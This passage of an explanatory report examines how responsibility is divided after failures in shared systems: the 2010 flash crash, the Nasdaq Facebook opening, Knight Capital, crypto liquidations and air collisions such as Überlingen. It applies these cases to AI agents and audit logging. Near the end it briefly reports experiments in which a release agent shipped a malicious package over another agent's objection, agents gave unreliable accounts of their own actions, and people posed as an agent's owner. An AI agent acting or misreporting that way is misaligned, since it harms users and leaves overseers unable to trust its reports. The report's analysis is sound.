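The amount Sarao owed was also unrelated to the damage done that afternoon. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) lists $12.9 million in profits to hand back and a penalty of $25.7 million. He had made those profits over several years, and the penalty was set at twice their amount.

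In January 2016, months before Sarao pleaded guilty, an economist, a law professor and an astrophysicist presented a detailed study of the trading record in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they blamed the state of the market combined with a large sell order executed in a particularly disruptive way. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it.

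The court's findings lend some support to doubts that Sarao caused the crash. He switched on his main program 3,653 times over the years the case covered, and the market crashed like this only once. He had also switched it off about a minute before the steepest fall began. But 6 May was among his most aggressive days, and traders who had already withdrawn because of false orders would not necessarily have returned within a minute. He probably made a fragile market somewhat more fragile. His conviction established that he had deceived other traders for years, but not whether the crash would have happened without him.

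In 2020, a US judge sentenced the trader to a year of home detention instead of prison, after prosecutors praised his help in catching other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail.

### Who kept their losses

The exchanges provided the quickest compensation, using their power to cancel trades they judge clearly erroneous. After the market closed on 6 May, the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices more than 60% away from the last price before 2:40. This cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

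Suppose a share had stood at $40 before the crash. An investor who sold it at $15 during the crash got it back. Another investor, who had acted no differently, sold at $17, just inside the limit, and lost $23.

Any threshold for cancelling trades will separate some that are nearly alike, but there was a reason to set it far from normal prices. A market in panic most needs buyers, and a firm whose bargains may later be cancelled will do better to stay out next time. The firm may also have sold something else to offset the risk of its purchase, and cancelling the purchase leaves it exposed on the sale. The weakness of the 60% rule was that the exchanges chose it after the crash, so nobody deciding whether to buy at 2:46 could know which trades would stand.

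CME Group asked for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling trades, and the SEC approved some in September 2010. When an event affects more than twenty stocks, exchanges now generally cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price. These cancellations shift losses between traders without any judgment of anyone's conduct, and they can happen within hours.

Regulators brought no case against Waddell & Reed, the company whose sell order began their account of the crash. In response to the reports, the company said that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract at the time and that it had not meant to disrupt the market. Selling in haste was not an offence. Regulators also did not punish the fast traders for selling quickly, or the exchanges for lacking a common trading pause.

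### New duties for the exchanges

Regulators put most of their effort into changing the shared trading system. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which automatically paused trading in a large company's shares on every US exchange if the price moved 10% in five minutes. Later that year it banned stub quotes.

A pause of this kind acts only after a bad trade has happened, so from 2013 the exchanges replaced it with price bands. Their computers average a share's price over the previous five minutes and refuse any trade too far above or below that average. For the largest companies the band is normally 5% either way. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops everywhere for five minutes. The exchanges also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market. The lowest threshold had been a fall of 10%,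 which the Dow did not quite reach on 6 May. The first halt now comes at 7%, and it was triggered on four days in March 2020.

These safeguards can interact badly. On 24 August 2015, after Asian markets fell steeply overnight, the bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses. Many of the paused securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they could not do so confidently while shares in the basket were paused. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

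In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI). It requires exchanges, clearing houses and some large private trading systems to keep their computers secure and able to handle heavy loads, test backup systems with their members, tell the SEC promptly when something breaks, and fix it. Exchanges owe these duties to their regulator, and the regulation gives traders no right to compensation for money they lose in an outage.

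### Nasdaq's Facebook opening

The failure that contributed most to the creation of Regulation SCI happened on 18 May 2012, when Facebook's shares were due to start trading on Nasdaq. An exchange opens trading in a new share with an auction, in which its software collects orders and calculates the price at which the most shares can change hands.

Nasdaq's software took a few thousandths of a second to calculate the price, then checked whether anyone had cancelled an order in the meantime. If someone had, it calculated again. Facebook attracted so many orders that new cancellations arrived during every calculation, and the software got stuck in a loop. Its designers had not considered that this could happen. The Amazon outage of 2025, by contrast, happened partly because a program did not repeat a check before acting.

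Engineers removed the check and completed the auction about half an hour late, using a list of orders that was 19 minutes old. More than 30,000 orders sat in the system for over two hours, and brokers could not tell whether they had bought or sold. Nasdaq ended up owing over three million shares, which it covered at a profit of about $10.8 million. The SEC blamed both the design and the managers' decision to go ahead before they understood the problem. In 2013 it fined Nasdaq $10 million, at the time its largest penalty against an exchange.

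A fine does not repay traders, and US law protects exchanges from traders' claims in two ways. First, exchanges have immunity when they act as regulators. Congress requires them to police their members under the SEC's supervision, and courts have reasoned that they need the same protection from lawsuits as a regulator when they do this work. In 2005, for instance, a federal appeals court threw out a trading firm's claim over Nasdaq's cancellation of its trades. Second, an exchange's rules can limit its liability. Nasdaq's rules, which the SEC had approved and its members had accepted, excluded liability for system failures and allowed only limited payments, in practice about $3 million a month.

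Members estimated their Facebook losses at several hundred million dollars. Nasdaq asked the SEC for permission to exceed its own cap, and in 2013 the SEC approved a scheme to pay up to $62 million. The scheme covered certain kinds of order, and members who took the money had to give up other claims. Nasdaq eventually paid about $42 million.

UBS, a Swiss bank, reported a loss of around $350 million, more than five times the size of the whole scheme. Its case also shows how a member's software can increase the harm from an operator's mistake. When no confirmations arrived, UBS's system repeatedly resubmitted its customers' orders, leaving the bank with far more Facebook shares than it wanted. A fair division of the loss would have had to weigh both Nasdaq's failure to send confirmations and the design of UBS's system, which treated unconfirmed orders as failed, but no court divided the loss.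 An appeals court in 2014 blocked UBS from taking its claim to arbitration.

Ordinary investors had more success against Nasdaq's immunity as a regulator. In December 2013 Robert Sweet, a federal judge in New York, dismissed claims based on Nasdaq's decision not to halt trading because that decision was regulatory. He let negligence claims proceed over how Nasdaq had designed and tested its software and promoted it to attract Facebook's listing, because those acts were commercial. Nasdaq settled in 2015 for $26.5 million.

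Judge Sweet's line is sensible. An operator deciding within minutes whether to stop a market will harm somebody either way, and fear of lawsuits could make it hesitate. The designers of an auction, by contrast, have months to consider what happens when many people cancel orders at once.

### Knight Capital

Ten weeks after the Facebook opening, a simpler failure nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a Nasdaq customer and one of the largest traders of US shares. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on only seven of eight servers because a technician missed one. The new software reused an on-off setting that had once controlled Power Peg, a program Knight had abandoned years before. On the eighth server, the setting still started Power Peg.

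When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders to fill 212 customer orders. It kept sending them after the customer orders were filled, because Knight had earlier moved the code that counted completed trades. In 45 minutes it made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent its staff 97 automatic emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them.

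The exchanges worked as intended, and so did the programs of the firms that traded with Knight. Almost all the trades stood, because prices had moved far enough to meet the new cancellation thresholds in only six stocks. Knight therefore bore the loss, survived on $400 million from outside investors and merged with a competitor the next year. In 2013 the SEC fined it $12 million under a rule, adopted after the flash crash, that requires brokers to have controls that stop faulty orders before they reach an exchange.

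Nobody seriously disputed that Knight should pay. Its name was on every order, it alone controlled the faulty system, and one missed server was the whole cause. If one depot agent broke its 100 kW limit and tripped the breaker by itself, the clinic's claim would be about as simple. Legal responsibility was harder to assign in May 2010 because thousands of firms were involved and there was no single fault like Knight's.

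### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Many crypto exchanges run the market, lend to traders, value the traders' collateral and sell it when it falls short, roles that US stock markets keep apart. This combination mattered on 10 October 2025, when President Trump threatened new tariffs on China and crypto prices plunged. Within about a day, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had built with borrowed money, a record at the time.

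Liquidation, the forced closing of a trader's positions, is automatic. The exchange continually compares the trader's collateral with the possible loss on those positions, and sells them if the collateral is too small. Each sale can push prices down further and trigger the next.

The dispute was about how Binance, the largest exchange, valued some of the collateral. Customers could post USDe, a token designed to stay close to one dollar, and two tokens that represented other coins. Binance valued all three largely by their prices on its own market. That evening USDe dropped to about 65 cents on Binance while it stayed near a dollar on its main markets elsewhere. Binance then valued a customer's 10,000 USDe at about $6,500, though it was worth nearly $10,000 on those other markets, and the customer could lose a position that had been sound a minute before. Guy Young, who founded the company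 behind USDe, argued that the token had worked throughout and that Binance had priced it from too thin a market.

Binance answered that the general crash had reached its lowest point before the three tokens lost their value, so its pricing could not have started the crash. If its timeline is right, that is a good defence against claims by traders elsewhere. It is not a defence against claims by customers whom Binance liquidated afterwards because of the tokens' low price. Binance in effect conceded this by paying about $283 million to customers who had used the tokens as collateral and adding the tokens' redemption value to its pricing formula.

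A few days later Binance announced a further $400 million in vouchers and loans for users and firms hurt by the wider crash, but denied liability for their losses. No court or regulator had set either amount. Binance decided who qualified and how to measure the loss, and it held the best records of the events. The payment was fast and, compared with Nasdaq's, generous, but customers depended for compensation on Binance's wish to keep their business.

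### From trading programs to AI agents

Several of these remedies would suit the depot. Its booking layer could pause all charging for a few minutes when demand jumps, since a van loses little by waiting. Like a price band, a cap on total power would block the ninth booking before any harm occurs. The selling program of 2010 also shows the risk of letting agents adjust their pace to how busy a layer is. If ten shopping agents each send more requests when traffic rises, and each counts the others' requests as traffic, they can flood a marketplace even though nobody is buying more.

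Exchanges can use such safeguards because a price is a public number, and a fall of 10% in five minutes nearly always justifies a pause. The power drawn at a depot is a similar number. Many harms among AI agents don't show up in any such number. When the release agent in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiment shipped a malicious package over another agent's objection, no measurement changed sharply. A layer operator would have had to decide beforehand which objections should stop a release.

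Cancelling trades is a remedy that applies only partly to AI agents. Agents that buy and sell through a marketplace could work under rules that undo extreme deals, with thresholds they know in advance. An exchange can reverse a bad trade because one party usually gains what the other loses. The clinic's $90,000 loss can't be reversed this way, because nobody gained the money and no operator can restore medicine that has become warm.

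Unlike most of the people in these cases, the clinic also never joined the market. UBS had accepted Nasdaq's rules, including the cap, and could have priced that risk or traded elsewhere. A contract between the booking firm and ten delivery companies does not ordinarily limit what a neighbour such as the clinic may claim.

The booking firm might still ask for the immunity that exchanges have, and it would have a case for one decision, the emergency stop. If it feared lawsuits from ten customers with empty vans, it might wait too long before cutting the power. Protecting emergency stops made in good faith would remove that fear. Broader immunity would be hard to defend. US exchanges have immunity because they do a public regulator's work under the supervision of the SEC, which can fine them when private plaintiffs cannot sue. If a private booking firm had the same immunity and no such supervisor,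 nobody could hold it responsible for leaving out the cap.

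## Air traffic control: how courts and investigators divided responsibility

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on the two planes died, including 52 children on their way to a holiday in Spain. By 2015, investigators and courts in Germany, Switzerland and Spain had reached six official conclusions about who or what was responsible, each different from the others.

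An air traffic control service is a layer operator, because it runs the system that keeps different airlines' aircraft apart. Over Überlingen, this service and an onboard safety system gave conflicting instructions. People also made mistakes, both that night and in the years before, so this was not a pure interaction failure like the one at the depot.

### How the on-board system pairs its instructions

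Large aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without help from the ground. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, each TCAS unit sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and calculates their distance, direction and altitude from the replies. It recalculates every second how long it will be until they are closest. At cruising height, the crew hears a first warning ("traffic, traffic") when about 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds, the unit instructs the crew to climb or descend, and the pilot should start doing so within five seconds.

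The collision-avoidance units in two converging aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If the aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the lower one is told to descend so that their paths do not cross. Over Überlingen, the cargo jet was about 50 feet lower, so its crew was told to descend.

TCAS issues its instructions in pairs, so each is safe only if the other crew also obeys. A pilot who does the opposite may fly into the space where TCAS has just sent the other aircraft.

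TCAS can remedy this by reversing both instructions. The version on these two aircraft could do so only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first instruction and at least four remained before the predicted collision. The aircraft also had to be already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and the reversal had to be predicted to give more separation than the original instruction. The designers set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less.

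### The last fifty seconds

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, whose Zurich centre also handled this part of German airspace.

| Seconds before collision | Zurich controller | Russian airliner | Cargo jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Tells the airliner to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | | |
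| 36 | | Starts to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the crew obeys |
| 33 | | Copilot points out the instruction to climb; the captain replies that the controller "is guiding us down" | |
| 29 | Repeats the order, then reports other traffic on the airliner's right | Acknowledges and keeps descending | |
| 22 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | Does not hear the cargo crew | | Reports a "TCAS descent" |
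| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

The controller's order came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. According to a simulation that the Swiss authorities cited, the TCAS instructions would also have worked if both crews had followed them. Instead, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

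TCAS had no access to the controller's radio messages, and the controller could not see TCAS's instructions because the automatic link that could have shown them on the ground was not yet active. Only the airliner's crew received both sets of instructions, and they had about half a minute to choose between them.

The rules should have settled whether pilots were to follow TCAS or the controller, but they were inconsistent. A technical annex from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, warned pilots not to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. But ICAO's operating procedures, where a pilot would be more likely to look, left the decision to the pilot's "best judgement". The airliner's flight manual described correctly following controllers' orders as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument.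 The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, although it also told pilots to follow its instructions without delay. The cargo crew had trained under clearer American guidance, so the two crews had different rules for using a system that depends on both making complementary choices.

According to Airbus, ICAO and national authorities decided after the accident that TCAS instructions take precedence over those of controllers. Airbus also developed an autopilot function that carries out the climb or descent while the crew monitors it.

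### The mistakes people made

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller did not notice in time that the aircraft were converging, and the airliner's crew kept descending after TCAS had told them to climb. It also named three systemic causes. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Skyguide's management had not ensured that controllers staffed every open workstation at night, and for years it had tolerated one controller working alone while the other rested.

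That night, the second controller had gone to rest about twenty minutes before the collision. Technicians were changing the computer system, which disabled the visual warning of converging aircraft and, for a time, the main telephone lines. The remaining controller did not know that the warning was off. A delayed Airbus was approaching a nearby airport, so he was moving between two workstations with different radio frequencies. The backup telephone he needed for that flight had failed. An alarm sounded in Karlsruhe about two minutes before the collision, and controllers there tried to telephone him eleven times. An audible alarm sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

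The BFU calculated that the visual warning would have appeared two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough for a routine correction. The controller made the mistake, but his employer, Skyguide, had removed most of the safeguards that would have caught it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes Skyguide as the most widely criticised party, and reports that the company accepted that its controller training and safety management had not worked properly.

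Russia, Switzerland and Bahrain objected to parts of the findings, though none asked for more criticism of its own side. BFU printed their statements in its appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Russia argued that the controller had misled the airliner's crew about the other aircraft's position, and that the cargo crew had heard his orders on the same frequency and could have avoided the collision. Switzerland wanted to add a third immediate cause, the airliner's descent below the 35,000 feet the controller had assigned. Bahrain, which licensed the cargo operator, wanted stronger criticism of Skyguide's management.

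### The German state and Skyguide's managers

The first important civil ruling concerned who is responsible for an operator working on another's behalf. Bashkirian Airlines, which had lost the airliner, sued Germany for €2.6 million. In July 2006 a court in Konstanz found Germany responsible, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). Germany had asked Skyguide to guide traffic in the area, but the court held that securing airspace is a task of the state and that Germany had never effectively transferred it to Switzerland, so Germany was responsible for Skyguide's failures. Germany appealed, then settled with the airline before a higher court ruled.

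If a power company hired the depot's booking firm to protect its line, the clinic might similarly argue that the company could not pass its duty to the firm. But the argument would be weaker because the Konstanz court relied on constitutional duties that private companies do not have.

Businesses also sought compensation for their own losses. At the time of the ruling, the cargo airline DHL and 19 insurers were claiming €36 million from Germany, and Skyguide's insurer was claiming €2.5 million from Bashkirian.

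Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees, and in September 2007 a court in Bülach convicted four of them of negligent manslaughter. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports one-year suspended sentences for three managers and a fine of 13,500 Swiss francs for the man in charge of the maintenance work. The presiding judge said that leaving a single controller in charge at night went completely against the principles of air traffic safety. Skyguide attributed the accident mainly to systemic causes "in the interplay between people, technology and procedures". The two positions are compatible because the court convicted the managers for failing to correct known weaknesses in the system.

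*The Überlingen Case* (2012), by Starrantino and Finocchiaro of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, presents the verdict as part of a shift from punishing the person closest to an accident towards holding management responsible. The verdict is weaker evidence for this shift than it seems, because the controller could not stand trial. In 2004, while he was under investigation, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision stabbed him to death.

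### The case against the makers of TCAS

Relatives of 30 passengers sued Honeywell and Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS), the two American companies behind the TCAS units. A federal judge in New Jersey declined to hear the case because it had too little connection with the state, and referred the families to the courts of Spain, where the airliner had been due to land. Under a treaty on product liability, the Spanish courts applied the law of each company's home state, New Jersey for Honeywell and Arizona for ACSS. The Tribunal Supremo, Spain's Supreme Court, ended the case with *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015), which also recounts the two earlier rulings.

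The families alleged three defects: TCAS should have reversed its instructions once both aircraft were descending, its software lacked an improvement that the makers already knew about, and the pilots' guide did not make clear that TCAS took priority over a controller. *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2015) compares how the three courts treated these claims.

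| Question | Barcelona trial court, 2010 | Barcelona appeal court, 2012 | Supreme Court, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reverse the instructions | No defect | Defect | Leaves the appeal court's finding in place |
| Missing software improvement | No defect | Defect | Excuses the makers |
| Unclear pilots' guide | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Air traffic control's part | 60% | None | Substantial |
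| Airliner crew's part | 20% | None | None |

The trial court assigned the remaining 20% of responsibility to the manufacturers. This limited what ACSS had to pay, because Arizona law divides damages according to fault. The court read New Jersey law as allowing shares only for defendants, so Honeywell had to pay the full damages even though the manufacturers were only 20% responsible. In one award, Honeywell owed $87,417 and ACSS owed $17,483. The awards for all 30 deaths totaled about $10.5 million.

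The appeal court blamed the manufacturers alone. It accepted that air traffic control had worked badly, but reasoned that TCAS exists for that situation. As the last barrier, TCAS was in the court's view the "final cause" of the collision. The court raised the awards to about $66 million, not counting what Honeywell had agreed to pay families who settled.

In January 2015 the Tribunal Supremo took a middle position. It rejected the manufacturers' argument that a safety device that fails is merely useless, since pilots and controllers had created the danger. The judges reasoned that people rely on airbags, seat belts and fire-protection systems to prevent harm that starts elsewhere, so a manufacturer is liable when a defect stops such a product from working and harms the people it should have protected.

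The judges excused the manufacturers for the missing improvement. Engineers had proposed it in 2000, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had prescribed the software's exact rules, and a manufacturer could not sell a unit that departed from them. The FAA approved a revised version only in April 2009, almost seven years after the collision. Units from several companies also had to coordinate in flight, so one company could not safely change its rules alone. The excuse depended on the regulator having dictated the design, and the judges stressed that meeting a minimum safety standard would not have been enough.

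Regulatory approval did not excuse the shortcomings of the pilots' guide. A manufacturer must warn of foreseeable misuse as well as explain correct use, and conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller were foreseeable. The lower courts had found that the guide shaped the airline's own manual. Partly for this reason, the judges saw no legal error in clearing the crew. The crew had also received confident orders from the controller and false information about the other aircraft's position.

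The judges disagreed most with the appeal court about air traffic control. They reasoned that a later barrier could not cancel air traffic control's responsibility, because its failures had been numerous and serious and it too exists to prevent collisions. Under Arizona law they halved ACSS's share for a typical victim, from $1.5 million to $750,000. Under New Jersey law Honeywell got no such reduction. The two companies had made the same kind of product, with the same defects, but owed different amounts for the same death because their headquarters were in different states.

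The finding that TCAS should have reversed its instructions is the least certain part of the outcome. BFU had concluded that the conditions for a reversal were never met. The appeal court decided otherwise after weighing conflicting expert opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld that finding without endorsing it, because it has only narrow powers to review evidence. The altitudes stored in the TCAS memory could hardly settle whether the aircraft had been 100 feet apart, because they were in steps of 128 feet.

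No court divided the whole responsibility among everyone involved. The Konstanz court ruled on Germany, the Bülach court on eight employees and the Spanish courts on two manufacturers. Each court could leave absent parties without a share of responsibility. The damages the manufacturers owed rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2012, partly because the appeal court assigned no share to Skyguide. If the clinic sued only the booking firm, the damages the firm owed could likewise depend on whether the law lets a court assign a share to the absent delivery companies.

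### The British shutdown of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a computer at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, stopped processing flight plans. Nobody was hurt, and the main dispute was over money.

An airline had filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two navigation points, one in North Dakota and one in northern France, that share the code DVL. When the NATS software calculated which part of the route crossed British airspace, it confused the two points and could not process the result. Its designers had programmed it to stop in such a case rather than pass dangerous data to controllers. The backup then took over, received the same plan and stopped too. All of this took less than a minute. The 1995 crash near Cali also began with two radio beacons that shared a code.

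Each computer did what its designers had specified for data it could not interpret. The backup protected against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the software, because it ran the same software. A second copy of the depot's booking layer would also have accepted the ten bookings.

NATS had about four hours of stored flight data, but engineers took longer than that to fix the problem. Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, so NATS limited the number of flights. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, found that the problem affected more than 700,000 passengers and estimated its total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

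Most of that cost fell on airlines and passengers. British law requires airlines to offer stranded passengers meals, hotels and either a refund or another flight, whoever caused the disruption. Airlines don't have to pay fixed compensation for delays in extraordinary circumstances such as this failure. They complained that they were paying for a failure they could not have prevented, but NATS did not reimburse them. The arrangement helps passengers, who have one obvious company to turn to. But the operator of the faulty system bears little of the cost, so it has less financial reason to prevent the next failure.

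### The Washington collision of January 2025

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter hit a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. PSA Airlines was flying the jet for its parent company, American Airlines. TCAS could not have instructed the jet's crew to climb, because it does not give such instructions close to the ground.

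The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River with a ceiling of 200 feet. The route passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, calculated that a helicopter at that ceiling could be as little as 75 feet below a landing jet even if both aircraft kept to their assigned paths. The NTSB also found more than 15,000 cases between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport came within about a nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet between them vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which designs such routes and runs the control tower, had the data but had not acted on it.

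In its final findings in January 2026, the NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route first among the causes, along with the agency's failure to review the route and its reliance on pilots to keep apart by sight. People also made mistakes on the night of the collision. The helicopter was flying above its altitude limit, its crew did not keep clear of the jet, and a controller was handling helicopters and airliners at the same time.

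Victims' families sued the US government and both airlines in a federal court in Washington. In December 2025 the government admitted that it had breached its duty of care to the victims and thereby caused the accident. It based this admission on the conduct of the Army pilots and the controller, not on the design of the helicopter route, which the NTSB soon put first among the causes. US law generally protects the government's policy choices from claims for damages, and the decision where to put a helicopter route may count as one. The families could therefore win compensation without any court deciding whether the route's design was negligent.

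The admission also left open how much the government should pay and whether the airlines should contribute. American and PSA denied responsibility and asked the judge to dismiss the claims against them.

### Why investigators do not assign blame

Safety investigators usually have no power to decide who must pay or who deserves punishment. BFU's report opens by stating that its only objective is to prevent future accidents. The Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final Report concerning the incident (Airprox) between DLH4161 and HB-VMV* (2004), on a near miss seven weeks after Überlingen, likewise states that the legal assessment of causes is not the investigators' concern.

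One reason is that a witness who expects prosecutors to read the transcript has an incentive to say less. The Zurich controller gave the BFU four interviews and answered every question fully, and much of what is known about his workload comes from them. If the depot's engineers had known the line's rating and left out the cap, an investigator with no power to punish them would be more likely to find out why.

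Another reason is that prevention requires a broader view of causes than a lawsuit does. BFU could criticise ICAO's wording without asking whether anyone could sue ICAO, and could list a crew's action as a cause without deciding whether the crew had been careless. BFU and the Spanish courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the airliner's pilots without either being illogical. The collision would not have happened without the pilots' descent, but they may have had understandable reasons for descending.

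Investigators' findings reach the courts anyway. Swiss prosecutors began their criminal investigation after BFU had published its report, as Starrantino and Finocchiaro note, and both sides in Barcelona relied on BFU's tables. American law is stricter. It bars lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, although they can still use much of the factual record. That seems a sensible compromise, because victims need facts they can rarely gather themselves, but a court should reach its own view of fault.

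### Traffic control for drones

Drone traffic services are aviation's closest parallel to the depot, because software coordinates aircraft that may have no pilot watching them. The European Union's rules for these services, known as U-space, have applied since January 2023. In areas that a member state designates, each drone operator must use a certified service provider, and several competing providers may serve the same area.

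A provider must identify the drones in the air, tell operators about restricted zones, supply information on other traffic and authorise each flight. Before authorising a flight, it must check that the planned path does not cross another authorised path at the same time, and it must exchange plans with the other providers. Police and emergency flights have priority, and otherwise the earliest request does. The depot's booking layer did not compare requests in this way.

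To prepare for accidents, the regulation also requires providers to keep operational records for at least 30 days, have arrangements to cover their liabilities in proportion to the possible damage, and agree with any subcontractor on how to divide liability. A separate EU regulation requires operators of heavier drones to insure against harm to third parties. But the U-space rules set no minimum amount of cover for providers, and they leave it to national law to determine who pays when drones served by different providers collide.

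The United States began with case-by-case approvals. In 2024 the FAA allowed the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to fly in the same airspace near Dallas, using shared flight plans to keep their drones apart. In August 2025 it proposed general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, companies that provide automated traffic services would need an FAA certificate, and the operating company, rather than an individual pilot, would be mainly responsible for a drone's flight.

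After a collision, a certified provider might argue that the regulator had approved its system. Honeywell and ACSS succeeded with that defence only on the one point where the FAA had dictated the software's exact rules. The European rules mostly state what a drone service must achieve and let the provider choose how, so a provider whose own software let two paths cross would have a much harder time using the defence.

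## Finding out what happened: records, identity and failure attribution

Investigators could reconstruct the Überlingen collision almost second by second from radar data, radio recordings and data stored in the on-board units. An investigator at the depot would start with whatever logs the ten delivery companies, their suppliers and the booking firm had chosen to keep. Even if those logs recorded exactly what each agent did, the investigator might not be able to tell from them why the line overloaded.

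### One booking across three companies

Suppose a separate company runs the depot's chargers. At 2:00 p.m. the booking firm sends its cheap-power signal, and three seconds later the ninth delivery company's agent asks for 100 kW. The booking firm accepts and passes the booking to the charger company, whose agent switches on the power at 2:05, and the breaker trips.

The signal, the request and the order to the charger each passed from one company to another. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every such handoff, showing which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. The depot investigator would also need to know whom the agent acted for, when it acted, and which version of the layer's rules applied.

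| Part of the record | Entry for the ninth booking | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The ninth company's agent, with its developer and software version | Nobody can connect the booking to a company |
| For whom it acted | The delivery company, whose dispatcher wants the vans ready by evening | An unauthorised booking looks like any other |
| Instruction received | The 2:00 cheap-power signal | Ten reactions to one signal look like ten separate decisions |
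| Output | A request for 100 kW | Nobody can add up the total |
| Time | 2:00:03 p.m. | Nobody can tell which bookings took the total past 800 kW |
| Rules in force | The version with a 100 kW limit per agent and no cap on the total | The firm could add a cap the next day, and nobody could prove that it had been missing |

Many logs record only agents' outputs, not their inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects failure attribution, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. With full records, an automated investigator identified the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the step where the failure began in 30%. Without the agents' inputs, those figures fell to 56% and 19%.

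The record also has to come from the software around an agent, because an agent's own account is unreliable, as Shapira and colleagues found.

### Joining the records

The three companies probably number their records differently. Within large computer systems, engineers solve this problem with distributed tracing. The first program assigns a trace number to a request and passes that number on with it. Every later step records the trace number, its own number and the number of the step that called it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for such records, has published conventions for describing agents' actions, tool calls and decision points. If all three companies followed these conventions, an investigator could trace the ninth booking from request to charger.

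But a trace normally follows one request. Ten bookings would leave ten normal-looking traces, none of which would show the overload. *AUDITA* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a design that would connect them by having every message cite the earlier messages it acts on. All ten bookings would cite the 2:00 signal, so an investigator who started there would find them all. Each sender also signs its messages with a secret digital key, so others can check who sent them.

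A signature does not stop a company from changing its log afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by including a short fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that if an entry is changed, the fingerprints no longer match. If the booking firm publishes its latest fingerprint every hour, it cannot secretly rewrite the afternoon's entries after the breaker trips. It could still leave a message out of the log in the first place. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent recording software number the messages on each channel. If message 43 follows message 41, anyone can see that one is missing.

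Sardianos and colleagues want every company to publish fingerprints of its messages continuously but disclose the messages themselves only under legal process. An investigator could then compare the booking firm's copy of the ninth booking with the charger company's. They would let a finding name a responsible organisation only if independent records from different companies support it.

Current protocols provide little of this. According to Sardianos and colleagues, MCP has no built-in audit function, and A2A supplies only an identifier for matching related messages. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) compares the native logs of three agent protocols, including A2A, with a joined record that also covers plans, agent selection and agent outputs. With the joined record, the average F1 score for identifying the problem agent after an incident rose from 29.7% to 95.5%. This score penalises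 both missing a problem agent and wrongly blaming another. However, the researchers designed the joined record themselves, and their incidents had a problem agent to find.

The most important fact at the depot is that the agents affected one another through the load on the power line. Even a perfect message log would leave this out, because none of their messages described the load. Du and Chen acknowledge that their system cannot detect influence outside the recorded channel. The record should therefore include the power company's meter readings, but the company may have no contract with the booking firm that requires it to supply them.

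### Whose agent was it?

A signature shows that the holder of a particular key sent a message. An investigator also needs to know which company deployed the agent and whether that company had authorised the action. The ninth agent might carry a credential stating that it acts for its delivery company, may book up to 100 kW and loses this authority at midnight. If it handed the booking to another agent, that agent's credential should identify both agents.

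A displayed name does not prove identity, and people in Shapira and colleagues' experiment exploited this by posing as an agent's owner. A2A's signed agent cards show who published an agent's description, but not who authorised a particular booking. Sardianos and colleagues report that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to the person who granted it.

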